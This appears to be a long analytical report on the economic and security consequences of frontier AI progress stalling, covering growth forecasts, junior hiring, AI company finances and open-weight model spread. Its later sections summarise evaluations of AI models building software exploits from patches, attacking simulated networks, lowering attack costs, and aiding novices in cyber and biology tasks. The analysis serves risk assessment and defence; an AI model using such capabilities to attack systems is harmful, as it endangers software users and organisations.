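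Because the estimate covers only demand, an analyst can add it to the productivity gain without counting anything twice. Combining the two matters most if investment collapses during a stall. Furman calculates that losing both the data-centre boom and the gains in AI shares would take about half a percentage point off growth in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. The middle case above adds about a third of a point to TFP each year. Over the first two years, the lost demand would roughly cancel the gain from wider use, and GDP figures would be a poor measure of how useful existing models were.

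These figures come from a single model, which responds almost symmetrically to booms and busts. A real crash in share prices could do more damage if it spread to lenders. But if AI reached a technical ceiling, companies might keep building data centres to serve customers, in which case much of the spending would continue.

### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) conducted the fullest survey of expert opinion, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 forecasters with outstanding records and 401 members of the public about the American economy. The median economist expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year in the five years to 2030, up from 2.4% in the previous five, and TFP to grow by 1.2% a year, up from about 1%.

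The economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The moderate scenario included AI that could do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days. Even if AI came to surpass people at most mental and physical work, the median economist expected GDP growth of only 3.3% by 2030. In explaining their growth forecasts, the economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion, and also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

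None of the three scenarios describes a stall, though the slow one comes closest. In it, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. Today's models can probably do the programming already, but today's robots are some way behind. An analyst who used the slow scenario to represent a stall would therefore be too pessimistic about AI's abilities in office work and too optimistic about them in physical work.

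Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' disagreement about 2050 came mainly from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than different views of AI progress. If the same is true of existing models, forecasters would agree on the technology after a stall but still expect very different economic growth.

Other forecasts have a similar spread. Karger and colleagues review estimates of extra TFP growth that range from Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year to as much as 1.3 points in a study by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. The middle case falls within the 0.25 to 0.6 points that OECD researchers estimated in 2024. Professional forecasters have become more optimistic since ChatGPT appeared. Their median forecast for productivity growth over the next ten years rose from 1.3% a year in 2023 to 1.8% in early 2026, according to Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters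 See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*

### A higher level or faster growth

All the task-based estimates describe a one-off rise in the level of output. Growth is faster while AI spreads, then returns to its old rate. If a total gain of 4% arrived along an S-curve with a growth constant of 0.5 a year, it would add half a percentage point to growth in the peak year and almost nothing ten years later, though output would stay 4% higher. A lasting increase of 0.3 points in annual growth would add less at first but make output 16% higher after 50 years. Extending the first decade's growth to 2050 is therefore a serious mistake in a stall, because no new model arrives to start another rise.

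Faster research is the most plausible way for a stalled AI to do more than this. Carollo and colleagues write that AI already appears to be speeding up research, and give as an example the recent "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But a one-off improvement in research also fades. In the growth models that Jones developed, each new advance is harder to find than the last:

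growth of TFP = constant × research effort / (level of TFP)^β

Jones and three co-authors estimated in 2020 that β was about 3 for the American economy. If TFP would otherwise grow by 1% a year, and existing AI doubles the effective amount of research, TFP growth jumps to 2%. It then falls to 1.6% after ten years and 1.3% after 25, and eventually returns to 1%. TFP ends up 26% higher than it would have been.

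Existing models are unlikely to double the effective amount of research, because research also includes steps that AI does not speed up. A chemist may read papers and analyse data five times faster but still has to wait for the experiment, and a drug company still has to wait for its clinical trial. If AI made 30% of research work five times faster, the effective amount of research would rise by about 32%. TFP would then be nearly 3% higher after ten years and about 10% higher in the long run, before allowing for the delay between a discovery and its use. This gain would still almost double the middle case, so a forecast that leaves out research is probably too low.

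Growth could stay permanently higher only if the amount of research kept growing faster than before. An AI that could carry out whole research projects without people would make this possible even if it never improved, because its owners could buy more chips and run more copies every year. If models only assist human researchers, the amount of research is limited by the number of people who can do the remaining steps. Existing models are already strong in mathematics, where a computer can often check the result, but when models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. If AI stopped improving now, it seems reasonable to forecast a higher level of output with a modest extra gain from research, and to treat permanently faster growth as a separate and unlikely case.

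## Estimating who gains and loses: workers, AI companies and countries

In the middle case for a technical ceiling, output per hour is about 6% higher after ten years. That gain could go to workers as pay, to employers as profit, to AI companies as fees or to customers as lower prices. Competition between equally capable models should leave AI companies with a small share. How much workers get depends on whether employers use AI to help them or to replace them.

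### Replacing workers and assisting them

Suppose AI lets each of the eight accountants handle twice as much work. If lower fees bring in twice as much business, the firm still needs all eight. If business grows by only half, it needs six. The firm could get down to six without dismissing anyone, by not replacing the next two accountants who leave. The losers would then be the two graduates who would have got those jobs.

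An analyst should therefore look at hiring first, then layoffs. If AI is replacing people, hiring should fall most in jobs where users hand whole tasks to it, and American data fit this prediction. Hiring should also fall further at firms that use AI than at similar firms that don't, but Danish data do not fit that prediction.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from a fixed set of American firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees in total. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could affect, then compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept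 pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

Young people in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before, so their employment fell because employers hired fewer of them. The fall was mainly in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to work through tasks themselves.

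Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all this. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the shortfall is smaller in national surveys. Education complicates the finding most. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the difference between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 points to 9, and the margin of error then includes zero. This could mean that a weak job market for graduates explains half the difference, or that AI weakened that market.

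Workers aged 22 to 25 hold less than a tenth of the jobs in the sample, so even if AI caused the whole shortfall, it would amount to only about 1% of all jobs in the sample. A large effect on one group can therefore occur without a visible loss of jobs overall.

The Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), identified which workplaces had adopted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 highly exposed occupations that included accounting. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared how adopters and similar non-adopters had fared since ChatGPT's release. The average effects on pay and hours were close to zero, and the estimates ruled out effects larger than 2%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged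 AI use than at others.

This is good evidence that adopting firms were not replacing their junior staff in 2024. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because the records end 18 months before the American ones. The comparison also can't detect effects that reach both groups, for example when a firm without AI stops hiring because it has lost clients to a firm with AI. The American 19% could reasonably serve as a high estimate of AI's effect on young workers in exposed jobs so far, and something near zero as a low one.

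Employers' accounts are closer to the low estimate. An OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries, described in Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026), found that 11% of firms using AI had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12% of firms not using it. Of the AI users that had cut staff, only 9% said AI played an important part. But among employers that said AI played a role, 47% said inexperienced staff had suffered more, and 9% said the opposite.

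### What layoff counts miss

Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 American layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that the count excludes hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. The payroll study found that young workers lost out mainly in these ways. The count can also be too high, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and some announced cuts never happen.

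Counts of job cuts attributed to AI are a poor measure of the technology, as the monthly figures show. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 such cuts in May and 1,265 in October. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reports a rebound to 20,992 in November. These swings reflect changes in which employers were cutting jobs and what reason they gave, not changes in how useful AI was.

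Goldman Sachs also uses a model to estimate AI's net effect on employment. In the spring, it estimated a loss of about 16,000 jobs a month, after allowing for jobs in which AI assists people. By June the estimate had fallen to 11,000, an improvement Fortune (2026) attributes almost entirely to data-centre construction. Challenger's count averaged about 12,000 a month from January to October, but the similarity is a coincidence, because Goldman estimates the net change in employment while Challenger counts announced job cuts.

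Construction jobs exposed to data centres have since reached 319,000 above their normal trend, so the cause of a stall matters to workers well outside the AI industry. If investment collapsed, many of these jobs would disappear within a year or two, while offices kept adopting existing models. IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026) reports a warning from Goldman that firms tend to automate faster in a downturn, so office workers could do worse as well.

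In the same analysis, Goldman expects AI to displace about 9% of American workers, or 15 million people, over ten years. Displaced workers are those who leave their present job, and many would find another. The forecast assumes that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%, so it is too high for a stall in which productivity rises by 6%. If displacement is proportional to productivity, the figure falls to 3.6%, or about 6 million people, which averages 50,000 a month over the ten years. This conversion is rough, but it is better than using the 9% unchanged.

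A stall would affect junior workers in two opposing ways. The hiring gap should widen at first as more firms adopt existing models. But some employers may be hiring fewer juniors now because they expect next year's model to do the work, and a stall would remove that reason. Firms that had stopped training juniors would eventually run short of experienced staff, whom existing models could not replace. Experienced accountants, for example, could then ask for higher pay, and firms would have to start hiring graduates again.

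### Why a lead becomes a commodity

The leading AI companies can charge well above their running costs because their newest models do things that cheaper ones can't. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). More worryingly, models less than about six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, according to the same filing, quoted in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

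In a stall, no newer model would replace that income. Competitors would match the best existing model, probably within months on public tests, and a tax software company could then switch to the cheapest provider. Providers would have to cut prices towards the cost of running the model. Prices would probably settle somewhat above that cost, because switching takes some work and large customers might pay extra for security or support.

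In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argued in March that large models had already become a commodity, because open-weight models had caught up and training a large model no longer gave a lasting advantage. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's accounts, which show that it charges almost seven times what it costs to serve its customers. Companies selling a commodity do not usually have such a large margin. Part of the margin may come from scarcity, since demand has exceeded Anthropic's computing power. Still, Grogan's argument fits a future in which frontier AI has stopped improving better than it fits 2026.

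OpenAI is in a weaker position. *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* (Jin) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter. The company has also been cutting prices to win customers. The loss includes spending on future models, so it does not show that OpenAI sells its services below cost. To break even at current prices, OpenAI would have to cut about 52% of its spending ($10.9 billion of $20.9 billion). Whether it could do so depends on how much of its spending goes to training and research, and how much is under contract.

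### A provider that stops training

The example below gives amounts per $100 of revenue, in proportions close to Anthropic's in the first half of 2026. The amount in the last column has to cover staff and other costs before there is any profit.

| Case | Revenue | Serving customers | Partners and marketing | Other chips | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still training | $100 | $15 | $19 | $36 | $30 |
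| Stops training and gives up the chips | $100 | $15 | $19 | $0 | $66 |
| Prices then fall 60% | $40 | $15 | $8 | $0 | $17 |
| Same, but it must keep paying for the chips | $40 | $15 | $8 | $36 | −$19 |
| Same, and use rises 2.5-fold | $100 | $38 | $19 | $13 | $30 |

People who expect AI companies to become very profitable once they stop training are assuming the situation in the second row, which lasts only until rivals catch up. After that, the result depends on whether the provider can get out of its chip contracts and how much more customers buy at lower prices. If use rises enough, the old training chips can serve the new customers, and the provider returns to its original financial position.

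Anthropic's real commitments are much heavier than those in the example. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. From early 2027, Anthropic can cancel one of these, its contract with SpaceXAI, with 90 days' notice. That would save about $37 billion a year and leave $66 billion a year to pay, roughly equal to its entire annual revenue at the third-quarter pace. The payments build up gradually, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* notes that the company had over $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. Anthropic could therefore survive a bad year or two, but not a permanent 60% fall in revenue with those contract terms.

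Customers could leave quickly. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* reports that five customers provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue and that many customers have no long-term contract. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that the commitments could become hard to meet if demand is nearing saturation, a much milder condition than a stall.

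Share prices would probably react before any of this showed up in the companies' accounts. In November Anthropic was seeking a valuation near $1.4 trillion, about $150 billion more than OpenAI's last one, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. That valuation is about 20 times Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter pace. Investors paying that much expect a far larger business, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI. Anthropic would be worth about $340 billion at five times the same revenue, which would still be a generous multiple for a company selling a commodity.

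Some of these results could reverse, depending on what caused the stall. If chip supply were disrupted, the contracts that look risky would become valuable, because other companies would pay high prices for the capacity. If a pause also applied to the companies behind them, the leaders could save on training without losing their lead, so their profits might rise.

### Whether cheap and free services would survive

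A developer's bankruptcy would not necessarily end its service. The weights would still exist, and a buyer could profit from running the model as long as customers paid more than the running cost. The old investors would bear the loss on training. But a court or a buyer might interrupt the service for a while, and a buyer who wasn't trying to win market share would end any discounts.

Free services are more exposed. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). If each of the almost 1.1 billion others cost $5 a year to serve, an invented figure, the total would be about $5.4 billion. A threefold fall in running costs over a year would cut this to $1.8 billion, which advertising might cover. OpenAI introduced advertisements this year, but their results are unclear. Free access will therefore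 probably continue, but with more advertisements, tighter limits and smaller models.

### Does a crash leave useful infrastructure behind?

Some people argue that a crash in AI investment would help diffusion by leaving cheap computing power behind. They usually cite optical fibre as the precedent. Telecoms companies laid far more of it in the late 1990s than anyone needed, and several of the largest, including Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt in 2002. New owners bought the cables for a fraction of their original cost, and the cheap capacity later carried online video and cloud computing.

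The economist Carlota Perez proposed a more general theory in her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. In an installation period, investors pour money into a new technology and its infrastructure, and end up speculating. After a crash comes a deployment period, when established businesses spread the technology through the economy and more people share the gains. Britain's railway mania of the 1840s fits the theory well, since the country still had the railways after the investors lost their money.

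The theory rests on only five technological revolutions, and Perez dated their periods with hindsight. It also gives no reason to expect a quick recovery. In her account, the deployment of mass production came after the crash of 1929, a depression and a world war, and it needed new institutions as well as cheap factories. If AI follows the same pattern, years of damage could come before the benefits.

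AI chips also stay useful for less time than fibre-optic cables. A cable lasts for decades, and engineers can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. Chips fail under constant heavy use, and newer ones outperform them. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 30% a year, a dollar will buy 3.7 times as much computing in five years. If investment collapsed or supply were disrupted, existing chips would become outdated more slowly, because fewer improved chips would reach the market.

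Suppose a chip costs $30,000, lasts five years and needs $3,000 a year for power and space. Its owner pays a total of $9,000 a year. After a crash, someone buys the chip when it is two years old for $6,000 and runs it for its remaining three years, paying a total of $5,000 a year. Computing is now 1.8 times cheaper, but better algorithms alone have recently cut the cost of a fixed capability about threefold a year, so the saving equals only about six months of that progress. Once the chip wears out, its owner must pay full price for a new one.

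Buildings, cooling, power connections and the models would all last much longer than the chips. Anyone can copy an open-weight model for almost nothing, so it resembles the abandoned fibre more closely than any chip does.

These benefits have to be weighed against the financial damage. In its November stability report, the Bank of England judged that share prices were stretched on some measures and depended heavily on technology companies earning the profits that investors expect from AI (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) adds that the largest data-centre companies have built up more than $4 trillion of financial exposure. The Bank warned that these companies' debts and other commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of future AI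 revenue, as they surely would in a stall.

The British Slow Burn scenario assumes that the large technology companies survive a market correction, but the Bank is concerned partly about those companies. It describes their financing as "complex, circular and opaque". Such financing makes trouble at one company more likely to spread to its lenders and suppliers. Recent falls of 4% to 6% in the main share indices have so far done little damage elsewhere. A larger fall could make banks less willing to lend to ordinary firms, including an accounting firm that wanted to borrow $60,000 to reorganise around AI. For the first two or three years, the harm from reduced lending would probably outweigh the benefit of second-hand chips.

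### Which countries gain

A country doesn't need its own AI company to benefit from AI. Suppose it has 5 million office workers, each costing $20,000 a year, and AI saves them 3% of their time. The saving is worth $3 billion a year. If employers pay an American provider $300 a year for each worker, $1.5 billion, or half the saving, goes abroad. If competition cuts the fee to $60, only $300 million does. Countries that use AI heavily but own little of the industry therefore have the most to gain when competition lowers its price.

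The United States would both gain and lose. American firms would get cheaper AI, but American AI companies and their shareholders would lose fees and much of the companies' stock market value. Countries that make chips and data-centre equipment would lose orders if investment collapsed. Countries that earn a large income from call centres and routine office work for foreign clients could lose more in exports than cheap AI saves them at home. Infobae reports a Goldman estimate that employment in American call centres is 39% below its trend, which is a bad sign for these countries, although some of that work may have moved abroad.

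Open-weight models protect a country against the loss of a foreign AI service only if the country has computers to run them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count in which only 30 countries had cloud data centres with AI chips. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China had about 15%. Countries without AI chips can still run small models on ordinary servers. These countries would benefit from a stall later than others, as developers fitted more of the frontier's abilities into small models.

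An interruption in chip supply would hurt these countries most, because richer customers would outbid them for online services and they would have few machines of their own to use instead.

### How Chinese models could become the default

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. If frontier progress stalled, the best American one would start out nearly three months further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one. A software company in Kenya or Indonesia that wants a model it can alter and keep would therefore probably choose a Chinese one. It would train the model on local languages and laws, build a harness around it, and hire people who know how to run it. Copying that work would cost other companies less than starting again with a different model.

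A stall would make such an early choice last longer. Now, a better model every few months gives developers a reason to switch. If an American company matched the Chinese models a year into a stall, few users would rebuild their software to switch to a product that was only as good.

China would earn little directly from models that people download for free. Its companies could sell hosting, support and perhaps chips to those users, and its developers would decide how the standard model answered questions about politics and history. Users can retrain a model to change such answers, but most won't check for them.

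The Chinese government would gain little power to cut these users off, because they would keep their copies of the models and future releases would matter less in a stall. Grogan similarly argues that a government can rely on a model whose weights it holds, whatever happens to the supplier.

Several things could keep Chinese models from becoming the default. Closed American services might become so cheap that few companies would run their own models, and Washington might press banks and allies to avoid Chinese ones. An American or European developer could also release a better open-weight model early in the stall, before most users had settled on one. To see which way a region is going, an analyst can look at which models its businesses run in products they depend on. Download counts are less reliable, because one developer may download ten models to test and keep only one, while a hosting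 company may download a model once and serve it to a million people.

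## Estimating the security risk when a fixed capability spreads

In August 2026, four months after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that did nearly as well on one test of turning software flaws into working attacks. Those four months are an example of preparation time, the time defenders have between when a dangerous capability first appears and when attackers can use it without safeguards.

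While frontier models keep improving, defenders repeatedly get such a window. If progress stalls, the last window closes, and attackers and defenders then work with the same tools. Makers of well-maintained software should benefit, because they can search their own code until the model finds no more flaws. People who depend on systems that nobody repairs should be worse off, and having the same tools as attackers offers little protection in biology, where defences take years to build.

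### Comparing preparation time with the time defenders need

A capability is most dangerous when attackers get it before defenders have had time to prepare. Suppose a software company with a new model needs one month to search its product for flaws, two months to write and test the repairs, and another six weeks before most customers install them, or about four and a half months in total. If attackers get an equal model after four months, they have two weeks to attack customers who have not yet updated. If they get it after seven months, the company finishes with more than two months to spare.

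Defenders can have less time to prepare than the lag between closed and open-weight models, which analysts often use as the estimate. An attacker might steal a closed model's weights or find a way around its safeguards. Defenders also lose any time they spend waiting for access. Few hospitals or small accounting firms received Mythos Preview, so most had to rely on their software suppliers to prepare on their behalf.

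Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call this window the critical period. They point out that the leading developers can use their better models to build defences against weaker ones, for example by finding flaws before attackers' models can. A stall ends that advantage once others catch up, but it also stops new windows from opening before earlier ones close. If a more dangerous model arrived every three months and each one required four and a half months of repairs, defenders would never finish, whereas in a stall they could work through the backlog.

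The last window should also be longer than the lag suggests, because after progress hit a technical ceiling, open-weight developers would probably need 4 to 8 months to match today's frontier on public tests. A break in chip supply might delay them further, but it would also leave defenders short of computing power for their own searches.

### How far open-weight models trail in cyber skills

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed public measurement. The British institute used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst might solve to eight that require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as the best closed models released four months earlier.

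The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI gave this result less weight because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also couldn't tell whether models got stuck because they lacked security skill or because they lost track of a long job.

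Other organisations have found similar lags. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, combined several cyber tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and also found the model comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. Lyptus Research's study found an average lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. In October, Epoch AI compared the newer GLM-5.3 with the closed frontier.

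| Study | Open-weight model | Lag in cyber skills |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, several tests combined | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| The Decoder, reporting Lyptus | Several | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The studies used different tests, so the larger figure for the newer model doesn't prove that open-weight developers are falling behind. AISI found that the gap had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The low end of the estimates is the safer assumption when judging whether defenders have enough time, because overestimating the lag could leave systems open to attack, while underestimating it would mostly make defenders hurry more than necessary.

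A model's lag in general ability is a poor substitute for its lag on cyber tasks. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to a model released six months earlier, but only four months behind in cyber ability. It was still well short of the best, scoring 21% on a benchmark of attacks on part of Google's Chrome browser, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.3 closed much of that distance two months later. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic ran the same benchmark, GLM-5.3 completed attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic sells a competing closed model, so its warnings about open ones deserve some caution, but the benchmark is public and others can repeat the test. Epoch AI's index suggests a wider gap, since a lag of six to seven months puts GLM-5.3 at the level of January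 or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. The window may therefore have closed for building attacks but not for other skills.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai produced through post-training alone, also shows that a dangerous capability may not stay fixed in a stall. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company rewarded the model for finding flaws and unintentionally more than doubled its score at exploiting them. If a stall allows post-training, developers could keep raising cyber ability, sometimes by accident. An analyst should therefore hold cyber capability fixed only if the definition of the stall rules out such gains.

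All these tests favour the attacker, because AISI's networks had no staff watching for intruders, none of the usual defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. However, the results may understate what the open-weight models can do, because AISI did little to get the best out of them.

### How quickly attackers can use a published repair

When a software maker publishes a patch for a security flaw, it also reveals that the flaw exists, and attackers try to exploit it before users install the patch. For most of software's history, turning a patch into a working attack took scarce expertise, which gave users some time to update.

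That protection has weakened. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's makers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. The Russian report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) adds that each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours.

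The six successes are not independent evidence. According to the same report, every attack also relied on one previously unpublished flaw, which the model found again each time and which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, has since repaired. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending. The finding shows that an open-weight model can successfully attack a major browser, but not that every browser is equally easy to attack.

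Tests of a closed model suggest that the problem extends beyond Firefox. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 recent fixes to the core of Windows, and the model built complete attacks from eight of them. SecurityWeek reports that it finished all eight within 18 hours, while Windows updates typically take seven days to reach 90% of the computers an organisation manages. Some computers don't restart to finish installing them until day 11. Using such an attack against real victims takes further work.

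Many organisations are much slower. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that the median company took 43 days to repair critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 the year before. The same article describes an attacker who had a working attack nine hours after a flaw was announced and aimed it at government customers.

The number of days at risk is the time to install a repair minus the time to build an attack. The ten-day figure below is a hypothetical value for skilled human work.

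| Computer | Repair installed after | At risk if an attack takes 10 days | At risk if an attack takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a promptly updated office | 7 days | 0 days | 6 days |
| At the median company, critical flaw | 43 days | 33 days | 42 days |

Faster attacks make the largest relative difference to organisations that update promptly, because updating quickly used to keep them safe. Slow organisations were already at risk for weeks, but their risk also rises, because at $1,000 or less per attack, criminals can exploit many flaws they would once have ignored.

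A stall would not shorten the time users take to install updates. But better models would no longer be making attackers faster, so any improvement in delivery would stay useful. The delay between publishing a repair and delivering it is probably the easiest to shorten, because the software maker controls it. In the Firefox case, even the most careful user could not have installed the repair in time.

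### When equal tools favour defence

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues for optimism. Mozilla used an early version of Mythos Preview to search Firefox for flaws and repaired 271 in one release. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 repairs. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla made 423 security repairs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

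Mozilla argues that attackers have had the advantage because they need only one flaw and could spend months of expert work finding it. Defenders had to protect a large amount of code with tools that missed flaws that experts could find. If models make every findable flaw easy to find, defenders can remove them all, since the number of flaws is large but finite.

A stall strengthens this argument because no better model arrives to reveal flaws that the old one missed. Suppose a fixed model can find 300 flaws in a browser, and each full search has an independent 50% chance of finding each one. After five searches and repairs, about nine flaws remain. After ten, the expected number is 0.3, and an attacker who runs the model once has about a one in seven chance of finding anything.

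The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that each search has an even chance of finding a given flaw. If the chance is only 10%, ten searches leave about 105 flaws. Flaws that are hard to find probably have odds this low, so a defender would have to spend much more than an attacker, who can stop after finding one. Bigger inference budgets would also let a fixed model find flaws that earlier searches missed. Large software makers can afford to keep searching, and they can check new code before releasing it, which attackers cannot do.

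The advantage depends on someone being willing and able to make the repairs. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) make the opposing economic argument. Attackers used to save tailored attacks for valuable targets because expert labour was so scarce. AI agents can try thousands of small targets, and each attempt costs so little that attackers can still make money when most attempts fail. Old network equipment, specialised machines and little-used websites would suffer most, since many have no one to maintain them.

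According to AISI, one full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 at advertised prices with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. If one attempt in a hundred succeeded at GLM-5.2's price, each success would cost $4,600 on average, and an attacker would lose money on any victim worth less. Suppose a criminal could extract an average of $2,000 from a small accounting firm. If running costs fell threefold a year, a success would cost about $1,500 after one year and $500 after two. Such firms would become worth attacking within a year, even though the model had not improved.

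The example leaves out costs that don't fall with the price of AI, such as moving stolen money and avoiding the police, so it probably makes small firms look too attractive as targets. But falling prices can still raise cyber risk while capability stays fixed, so a stall forecast shouldn't assume that the risk stays constant.

### How much a model helps an unskilled attacker

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial for the British institute that tested whether AI turns ordinary people into capable attackers. The researchers gave 157 people a series of security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with access to AI models. AI made no statistically significant difference to most groups' chances of completing a whole attack, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks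 with or without it.

Beginners gained the most. On the easiest attack, AI raised their completion rate by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for people with technical experience. It helped beginners mainly at the start, perhaps by giving them enough skill and confidence to continue. Half of the people using AI had requests refused, which would not have happened with a modified open-weight model.

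The trial measured how well people worked with the models of 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, so it is a weak guide to agents that do most of the work themselves. In Anthropic's tests, reported by Kumari, the small version of GLM-5.3 built an attack from publicly known flaws with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing. In *a year to fix security*, the software developer jyn argues that almost anyone with some savings could keep that version running day and night. But the people in Anthropic's test were security researchers, and a beginner lacks the knowledge needed to choose the right flaws.

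Attackers have begun using such tools. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the security firm Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. A few incidents cannot show how fast misuse is growing. Yearly counts of successful break-ins at organisations of similar size and with similar defences would be better evidence.

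### What controlled studies show about biology

Biologists worry that AI could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Two studies published in February 2026 gave very different impressions of that risk.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices on biology tasks done on a computer. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets of problems for which expert scores were available. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices didn't know how to get the best answers from the models.

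*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked through tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

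The difference between those percentages is meaningless, since only four people succeeded in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues therefore also combined the results of all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

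AI may have helped so much more on a computer than in the laboratory partly because laboratory work requires manual skills that are hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. Bad advice also mattered. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice.

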